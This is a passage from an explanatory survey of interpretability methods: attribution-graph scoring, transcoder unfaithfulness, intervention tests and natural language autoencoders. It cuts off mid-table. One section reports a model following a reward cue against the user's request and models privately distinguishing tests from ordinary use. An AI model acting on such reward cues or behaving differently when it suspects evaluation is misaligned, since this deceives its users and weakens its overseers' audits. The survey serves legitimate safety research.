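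The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at an input token. At each node, the walk follows one incoming edge, chosen with probability equal to the edge's weight, and it stops when it reaches an input token or an error.

Take a graph with one output and one feature, $f$. The output gets 0.8 of its input from $f$ and 0.2 from error. The feature gets 0.7 of its input from the prompt and 0.3 from error. A backward walk can follow three routes:

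| Route, from source to output | Influence |
|---|---|
| Prompt → $f$ → output | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Error → $f$ → output | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Error → output | 0.20 |

The replacement score is 0.56.

Completeness gives partial credit. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains, it is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. If $I_t$ is that influence and $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error, then

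$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t},$$

where the sum covers the nodes that have inputs. The influence of $f$ is 0.8. An output node has no influence on itself, so Ameisen and colleagues use its probability as its weight in their pruning code, which is 1 here because there is only one output. Completeness is therefore

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.36}{1.8} \approx 0.76.$$

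The error that reaches $f$ lowers both scores, but completeness still gives credit for the well-explained step from $f$ to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for one representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the PLT graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs were almost equally complete, but the CLT graph had a much higher replacement score.

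Path length probably explains most of this. Suppose every node in a chain gets 20% of its input from error. Completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ after two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ after four. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. So the CLT's better replacement score seems to come more from having fewer steps than from smaller errors at each step. Having fewer steps is an advantage only if the skipped steps merely repeat earlier ones.

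Because the calculation ignores signs, two large edges that cancel out still count as influential. More importantly, both scores describe the local replacement model. A score of 1 would mean that the graph had no influential errors, but it would not show that the original model used the features in the graph.

### Pruning and competing definitions

Unpruned graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers remove the least influential nodes and edges before reading them. Pruned nodes then count as error, which lowers the scores. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues list the following results, where a lower threshold means heavier pruning:

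| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in papers are simpler still, with a handful of boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". A good score for a graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagram most readers see.

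Scores with the same name may not be comparable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of the scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, that give credit only to features that have been sorted into groups. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, uses "completeness" for a different measure, which is how much of an image classifier's performance is lost when a set of features is removed. Its best method scored 99.6% on one classifier, but randomly chosen features still scored 78.1%. The paper's separate "faithfulness" score, which measures how much of the classifier's behaviour the chosen features can reproduce on their own, distinguished the two much better, at 94.1% against 30.2%.

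### Scores that move in opposite directions

In a joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind compared several designs on small open models. They found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally achieved better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2, even with about the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic.

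Adding a *skip connection* (a linear shortcut from a transcoder's input to its output) to PLTs lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not improve the replacement score. This is probably because the shortcut also passes along errors from earlier layers. Everything the shortcut carries counts toward lowering reconstruction error, but only the part that started out as features counts toward the replacement score.

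In another experiment, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues further trained PLTs that already had skip connections so that the replacement model's output probabilities would match GPT-2's. The KL divergence improved clearly, falling from 0.33 to 0.20. The share of variance that the transcoders failed to explain barely changed (0.226 to 0.23), and the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A proxy can thus match the target's outputs more closely while its features account for a little less of the computation, and a developer who reported only the KL divergence would miss that decline. The researchers think a different training setup might avoid it.

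### How the choice of prompts changes a score

The 50% agreement for the 18-layer model comes from a difficult test. Ameisen and colleagues sampled short passages from a public dataset and kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. They wanted to leave out "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, which almost any model would predict correctly.

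A replacement model's score depends on the mix of tokens in the test. Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 95% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones. If the test contains only hard tokens, the model scores 50%. If 60% of the tokens are easy, the same model scores $0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 77\%$.

The other condition, that the original's prediction was correct, excludes all of the original's mistakes, so the 50% doesn't measure how well the replacement reproduces them. Those mistakes may be the cases that matter most for safety work. Takao and Miyakawa's comparison of mice and people had a similar problem because it included only genes that had responded in both species.

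*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7% top-token agreement, for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, built with PLTs. The paper studies agent memory, the systems that let an AI assistant store facts from one conversation and use them in another. Its prompts had fixed templates and stopped partway through a structured answer. In one of the three tasks, the next word had to be "add", "update", "delete" or "none". Agreement should be much easier to achieve with so few plausible continuations than on varied text.

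The 98.7% and 50% figures come from different models, transcoders and prompts, so they don't show that the first replacement model is twice as good, or that PLTs are better than CLTs. Agreement figures also depend on whether the researchers left the error terms in, since agreement is guaranteed when all of them are in place and attention is frozen.

A replacement can match a model's correct answers without researchers finding the features responsible for them. Mao and colleagues found that for two of the three memory tasks, disabling the ten most important features in the small model had no detectably greater effect than disabling random ones, even though agreement was 98.7%.

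### Replacement in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that makes images from written descriptions. It starts with random noise and removes it in four steps. Its first 19 blocks have separate MLP layers for image and text, and its other 38 process the two together. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for image and one for text in each of the first 16 blocks.

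The researchers compared the *latents* from the original and replacement models, because an image has no "next token" to compare. Latents are the compressed form of the image that the model produces before turning it into pixels. With all 32 transcoders in place and no error terms, the average *cosine similarity* over 512 prompts was 0.784, where 1 means that the two latents point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The images kept their general composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. To judge how good 0.784 is, we would need to know what two unrelated images would score. The score would probably have been lower with the whole network replaced, since the last three of the 19 blocks and all of the other 38 still ran as normal.

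The local replacement model necessarily scored far higher. When Mazur and colleagues used it for only one step, the similarity was 0.985 if that was the first step and 1.0000 if it was the last. The small shortfall came from rounding errors, which the remaining steps amplified. Because the transcoders were the same, nearly all the improvement over 0.784 came from error terms and frozen values. In the pruned graphs for image features, other features supplied only 46% of the total, and errors supplied 30%.

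Reconstruction errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 for the image transcoders but only from 0.001 to 0.011 for the text transcoders. Mazur and colleagues attribute this difference to the text layers doing simpler work. However, the software pads every description to 512 tokens, so most of the text data came from padding. The text errors may be low partly because the model's response to padding is easy to reconstruct.

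### Which models have transcoders

Most researchers use transcoders that others have trained, because training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours.

Ready-made transcoders are now available for more models. The Python Package Index page for *circuit-tracer*, the main open-source tool for making attribution graphs, lists transcoders for Gemma-2, Llama-3.2, Qwen-3, GPT-OSS and Gemma-3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Only Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B have cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 have only per-layer transcoders (PLTs), so a researcher's choice of model can also determine the type of proxy.

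One of the tool's demonstrations uses transcoders from the base version of Gemma-2 to study the version that Google trained further to follow instructions. This avoids training new transcoders, but it adds another inference from proxy to target. The transcoders learned to imitate the base model's MLP layers, and the further training may have changed those layers. Researchers who reuse transcoders this way should measure the reconstruction error again on the instruction-trained model.

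### What a small disagreement can contain

A replacement model that captures 90% of the original's behaviour may still not capture most of what matters. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) illustrates this with much simpler proxies. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions and, for comparison, another directly to the real costs.

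He scored the results with $R^2$, the share of variation that a prediction accounts for:

| Prediction | Compared with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to real costs | Real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | The network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | Real costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate agreed closely with the network but predicted real costs worse than the ordinary linear formula did. A linear formula can do better than the surrogate, since the ordinary one reached 0.78. The 8% of variation that the surrogate missed contained everything that made the network worth using.

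Agreement can also stay the same while the network becomes less reliable, so measuring agreement alone can miss the change. Eshbaugh trained another network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% by income. A linear surrogate matched this network with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.65 in both middle-income and high-income areas. The network predicted prices much better than the surrogate in the middle-income areas, but worse in the high-income areas, which were not in its training data.

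A surrogate meant to describe a network should reproduce the network's mistakes too. Transcoders have to match more than one final number, but as in the insurance example, the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. Haiku's CLT left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained, and that percentage alone doesn't show whether the missing part is noise or something the model needs for a particular task.

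## Whether a replacement model uses the original's mechanisms

The scores discussed so far all compare a replacement model with the original while both run without intervention. To compare their mechanisms, researchers have to change something inside the original and check whether it reacts as the attribution graph predicts.

### Testing a graph on the original model

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C makes the model more likely to answer X. To test this, researchers

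1. run the original model on the prompt and use the transcoder to work out how active A is;
2. choose a new value for A, work out how it would change the MLP outputs that A writes to, and hold those outputs at the altered values over a range of layers;
3. run the rest of the original model and measure B, C and the probability of X.

Ameisen and colleagues call this *constrained patching*. They hold the outputs fixed because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and in the original model an earlier layer's output may help cause a later layer's output. Adding the change again at each layer could count some of A's effect twice.

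In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues sorted features into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital" before measuring anything, then suppressed each group in Haiku. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but barely affected "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" did the reverse. Haiku's answers also changed in ways that matched the group labels. Without the Dallas features it named other state capitals, and without "say a capital" it gave words that weren't capitals. The most specific test replaced the Texas features with California features, which produced "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

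Some of these results are better evidence than others. Suppressing "Dallas" was almost bound to weaken "Texas", because researchers calculate both the edge in the graph and the effect of the intervention from the same encoder and decoder vectors. With attention frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a fixed sum. If the altered layers run up to the layer where the second feature reads its input, the test can't fail. The later effects, on feature C and the answer X in the example above, are the informative ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's actual output, and by that standard "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than the drop in the Texas features.

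Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 was partly right. It has one path that computes the last digit and another that estimates the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku output 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and the last digit changed to that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku output 91.

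Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". They usually change a group of features at once and check only whether the effects go in the predicted direction, although the graph also predicts how strongly each feature affects every other. They also try the intervention over different ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect, which inflates the results. If an intervention had no real effect and 17 layers each gave an independent noisy measurement, the largest measurement would average about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. A control that suppressed random features would also have to use the layer range with the largest effect.

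The researchers also have to judge how strongly to intervene. Setting a feature to zero often changes little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, suppressing the "say _A" feature at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on "DAG", and a clear effect required −5. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. But an intervention as strong as −5 may also put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

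Finally, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the original's attention patterns during the test, so suppressing a feature can't change which words the model attends to, even if it normally would. The test therefore misses these effects, as the graph does.

### How well the predictions hold on average

Case studies can't show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on their 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they suppressed every feature in the graph one at a time and measured how much the others changed. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects in the right order of size. The graph therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking (0.72 squared is 0.52).

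That is a useful level of prediction, but the researchers ignored signs, so the graph's prediction that one feature excites another would count as a success even if the first feature suppressed the second. They also altered three layers at a time, so the comparison probably includes some of the direct effects that are bound to agree.

Another experiment tested the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers made the same small change to the original model and the replacement at one token, then subtracted each model's undisturbed activations from its changed ones to find the effect. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

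A cosine similarity of 0.8 means the two effects point about 37 degrees apart. If two vectors have cosine similarity $c$, the smallest possible normalised error between them is $1 - c^2$, which is 0.36 here. The reported 0.4 is close to that minimum, so almost all of the error after one layer seems to come from the direction of the effect rather than its size.

The errors compound over later layers. Agreement in direction declines gradually, but the sizes of the effects become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model freezes the step that rescales the residual stream. Larger CLTs, which reconstruct the original's activations better, did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. A proxy that matches the original's activations more closely can therefore reproduce its mechanisms no better, or even worse.

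PLTs were not clearly more faithful than CLTs. The direction of their effects matched the original model's about as well. Their normalised error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster after several layers.

The success of the Dallas interventions is a little puzzling because their effects had to travel through many layers to reach the answer. The most likely explanation is that strongly changing a group of features can produce the right word even if most of the graph's finer predictions are wrong. The evidence that Haiku uses something like a Texas step here is much stronger than the evidence for the individual edges in the graph.

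### A feature for an example the original never memorised

In a real language model nobody knows the true mechanism, so researchers also build tiny networks whose mechanism they choose themselves. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that computes absolute values. For each input number it has two neurons:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

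where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Each number goes through its own pair of neurons and has no effect on the others.

Trained on random inputs, a transcoder recovered almost exactly these features. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder now learned an extra "datapoint feature" of the form

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

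which detects $p$ and outputs $p$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, the feature has an activation of $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$ and gives exactly the right output. On $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$ it is off. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$.

The original network did not memorize $p$, so an explanation based on memorization is false. The sparsity penalty still favors that explanation, because it needs only the datapoint feature to be active, while the correct explanation needs three active features, one for each 1 in $p$. A dedicated feature is worthwhile only if $p$ appears often enough. Olah found that the result depended on the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength, which makes sense because that product is roughly how much the feature reduces the transcoder's average penalty. Real training text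 contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so some passages easily appear often enough.

A small change to the input exposes the false mechanism. Lower the first number in $p$ from 1 to 0.9, and the original outputs $(0.9, 1, 1)$. The datapoint feature with the values above outputs $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, because it treats the three numbers as a unit. The *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input, records this difference. For the first three numbers, the two Jacobians at $p$ are

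$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. Computing whole tables would be extremely expensive, since a layer with 4,000 inputs and outputs has a Jacobian with 16 million entries for every token. But for a suitably chosen random vector $v$,

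$$\mathbb{E}_v \left\| J_{\text{original}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \right\|^2 = \left\| J_{\text{original}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2,$$

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries. In effect, training nudges both layers in a random direction and penalises the transcoder for responding differently, which is much cheaper. In the toy model this removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three numbers still came out slightly distorted.

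The method has theoretical limits. A transcoder could artificially improve its Jacobian match by learning features with large weights and very high thresholds. Such features would affect the Jacobian a lot but hardly be active, so they would add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian includes small responses from those other concepts. Olah regards these responses as a side effect of superposition that a transcoder shouldn't copy. He describes the note as very preliminary, and it doesn't test the method on a language model.

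### A two-step calculation turned into a lookup table

Olah's example involves a single layer. CLTs can also go wrong because their features write to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that their CLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" left out both repeated Copenhagen features and an interaction that appears in the PLT graph. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph omits a real interaction.

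*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, demonstrates the problem in a network with a known mechanism. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer checks each pair:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

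If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 in every other case.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true" and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four activated when a pair matched. The CLT had replaced the original's two-step calculation with a one-step lookup table. A PLT trained on the same network kept the two steps, because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

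The CLT's penalty adds much less for an extra decoder than for an extra feature, so it favours the shortcut of letting a feature that is active in an early layer do the later layers' work as well. The penalty applies to the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. One feature with two decoders of length 1 has a combined length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate features with one such decoder each have a total length of 2. The tanh function widens the gap. A feature with one such decoder has a penalty of $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. Giving it a second decoder raises the penalty to $\tanh(1.41) = 0.89$, while adding a separate feature raises the total to 1.52.

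An ordinary intervention test would not detect this error. For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, suppressing the CLT feature that detects this input removes the feature's contribution to the first layer. As a result, $e$ and $g$ fall to 0, and the original's second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$. The answer changes from "true" to "false", as the CLT's graph predicts, even though the graph is wrong about how the network reached its original answer.

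To find the error, someone would have to intervene between the two layers, for instance by setting $e$ to 0 just before the second layer reads it. This would change the original's answer, although the CLT's graph has no path from $e$ to the answer. But a researcher who had only the CLT would have no reason to try this intervention. The example illustrates Šekrst and Geld's worry about tests that manipulate the transcoder's own features.

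This result is mildly reassuring for the Dallas case. A CLT tends to leave out intermediate steps, so this bias is unlikely to explain why the graph contained a Texas step. It could, however, exaggerate the shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside that step. The bias is more likely to mislead when it supports claims that intermediate steps are absent, such as that a model merely memorised an answer or did no hidden reasoning.

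### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The same researchers looked for signs of the problem in real language models. They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small in closely matched ways. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had a similar number in every layer. They also computed graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that others had trained. Nearly all of the CLT's direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers, but the PLT's came about equally from all of them.

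The layer counts can't distinguish skipped steps from harmless merging. Skipping steps would be expected to produce this shift towards the early layers, but even a perfectly faithful CLT would show some shift, because it is designed to represent a repeated feature once, where it first appears.

In one detailed case, Gemma 2 completes a phrase from the MIT licence, a standard text used with a lot of free software. Given "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it continues with "sell", as the licence does. The PLT graph attributes this to two groups of features, one for words related to selling and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling", and the same features had a similar effect on an invented licence.

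The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the PLT's verb features. The CLT's graph ran almost directly from the words of the licence to "sell". A reader would conclude from the PLT graph that Gemma 2 uses general grammar with a small memorised correction, but from the CLT graph that it simply memorised the text.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows Gemma 2's true mechanism here, and that the extra structure could be an artifact of the PLT. The PLT's explanation seems more likely, because the verb features affected the original model's grammar on text it could not have memorised. However, the case study covers only one phrase in one small model.

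### Whether a wrong mechanism matters if the predictions are right

Some readers of the study questioned whether the lookup table was a real fault. One said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1.

A simple lookup table could recognise the combination $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ with the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ and the other three "true" combinations with similar features. This table gives the same answer as the original network on all 16 ordinary inputs. But when $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original has $e = 2$ and its answer is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, or "true", which is wrong because $c$ and $d$ are the same. All four of the table's features are 0, so it answers "false" and does not predict the original's mistake.

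One of the study's researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. An explanation of how one works would be false of the other, even though their answers always match.

The reply is right about what the word means, but the objection is closer to what most safety work needs. An auditor cares about the mechanism mainly because it helps predict what the model will do in untested situations. Nobody has thought of the situations that matter most, so the auditor can't check those predictions in advance, and evidence about the mechanism partly makes up for the missing tests.

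Simplified models had already failed on new inputs several years earlier. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in long strings with 20 types of bracket. They handled new arrangements almost perfectly, but got about 75% right when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training.

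The researchers then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, reducing them to four dimensions. The simplified version still made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements from the training data. On new arrangements, it made many errors where the original was right, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated what the original could do.

In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on deeply nested brackets, where it did slightly better, so using it as a proxy would hide some of the original's failures.

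They found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger where the model had to use one piece of information precisely, as in matching brackets, than where several nearby clues pointed to the answer. These proxies were much cruder than transcoders, and the models were small, so the gaps may differ in size for transcoders trained on large models.

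### Proposed remedies for cross-layer transcoders

The researchers behind the XOR example suggested several changes to CLTs in 2026 but had not yet tested them systematically. The simplest is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to ten layers is ten times the penalty for writing to one, instead of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers and made training harder to tune.

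Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of layer-to-layer connections from about 3,200 to about 400 and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Features could still skip steps within their five layers, but they couldn't jump from the first layer to the last. A third proposal is to penalise CLTs that use far more features in some layers than in others, but this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does very little.

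Jacobian matching might also help here. In the XOR network, the second layer's output changes when its input changes, but the CLT's reconstruction of that output depends only on features from the first layer. Penalizing this difference would discourage the shortcut.

Until one of these works on a large model, the most practical safeguard is probably to build both a CLT and a PLT for the same model and investigate where their graphs disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it might seem, because both are trained with sparsity penalties and could share the fault Olah described.

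### When the proxy is a description in words

A newer tool does away with graphs and labels and describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training adjusts both to minimise

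$$\mathbb{E}\,\left\| h - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(z) \right\|^2.$$

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLAs' descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

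The descriptions are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but the formula above doesn't require them to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalised the verbaliser when its output differed too much from that style.

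The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but their descriptions contained many false claims. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true.

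*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a more severe test. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's honest summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false claims. They asked another version of Claude to judge whether the NLAs' descriptions were true of the text.

| Starting summaries | Variation recovered | Claims judged true |
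|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed the activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. In the honest version, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training.

Part of the explanation may be that reconstruction depends on only a few words in each description. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that last word, still recovered 67% of the variation. The false statements may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn to decode. Training did remove content that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting summary, it disappeared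 within 100 training steps.

These NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's. The same study found that the one trained on Opus 4.6 was accurate in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about other details. Yet it recovered only 61% of the variation, less than either of the small ones. The comparison is rough because the target models differ, but it is another sign that reconstruction is a poor measure of whether an NLA's claims are true.

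These figures all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check and matter more for safety. Šekrst and Geld separate two parts of a typical description. Suppose an NLA outputs a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for reconstruction. The second part says what the state does. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

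An intervention can test the second part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", rewrote it to be about a mouse, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then pushed the original model in the direction given by the difference between the two resulting vectors. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or a related rhyme. In another experiment, a system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushing the model in the same way made it give odd numbers more often.

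Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect the state to the model's behaviour, but not that they show it is a *belief* about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a simple tendency towards even numbers, could respond to the push in the same way. They make the same point about tests for whether a model privately suspects it is being evaluated. Descriptions of Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to produce fewer mentions. This is good evidence that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but the model could be reacting to artificial wording without concluding that it is in a test.

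They propose separating the identifying and explanatory parts of an NLA's description, and treating the explanatory part as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. This is feasible for an ordinary behaviour such as rhyming, but for a hidden goal in a deployed model, researchers may have no independent way to know the right answer.

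## Using one language model to explain another

Replacement models and natural language autoencoders require the target's activations, which outsiders can't get for a closed model. Outsiders usually have only an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns text, so academics and auditors study open models and hope that their findings also hold for closed ones. Engineers fit a replacement model to its target, but nobody trained Llama to imitate GPT-4o, so researchers have to measure how similar those two models are.

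Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, proposed a way to measure it, and part of their method works through an API alone.

### Reading a closed model through two probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the text. A transformer calculates these from its final vector $z$. It multiplies $z$ by a fixed vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1:

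$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C.$$

The constant $C$ depends on every token in the vocabulary, so nobody can work it out from the handful of tokens that an API returns. But it is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when researchers subtract one log-probability from another. For a true-or-false question,

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}).$$

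This difference, the *log-odds*, measures how far the closed model's final vector points towards "true" rather than "false", so an outsider can read one coordinate of $z$ without seeing the rest.

To find out which parts of a prompt matter, researchers delete one part at a time and record the change in $\ell$, which they call a *leave-one-out attribution*. Suppose a model has to say whether cars can use a bridge. The passage says that the bridge opened in 1931 and that only pedestrians and cyclists have been allowed on it since 2015. Some invented numbers:

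| Text shown to the model | P(true) | P(false) | Log-odds | Attribution of the deleted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.89 | |
| Without the 2015 sentence | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | −2.89 − 0.69 = −3.58 |
| Without the 1931 sentence | 0.06 | 0.88 | −2.69 | −2.89 + 2.69 = −0.20 |

The 2015 sentence pushes the answer strongly towards "false", and the 1931 sentence hardly matters. Another model might answer "false" just as confidently because it learned about the bridge in training. Deleting the 2015 sentence would then have little effect on the second model's answer, because that answer would depend on different information from the first model's.

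### Four levels of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues define four levels of fidelity between a proxy $P$ and a target $T$. Each is an $r^2$, the squared correlation between two lists of measurements:

| Level | Formula | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
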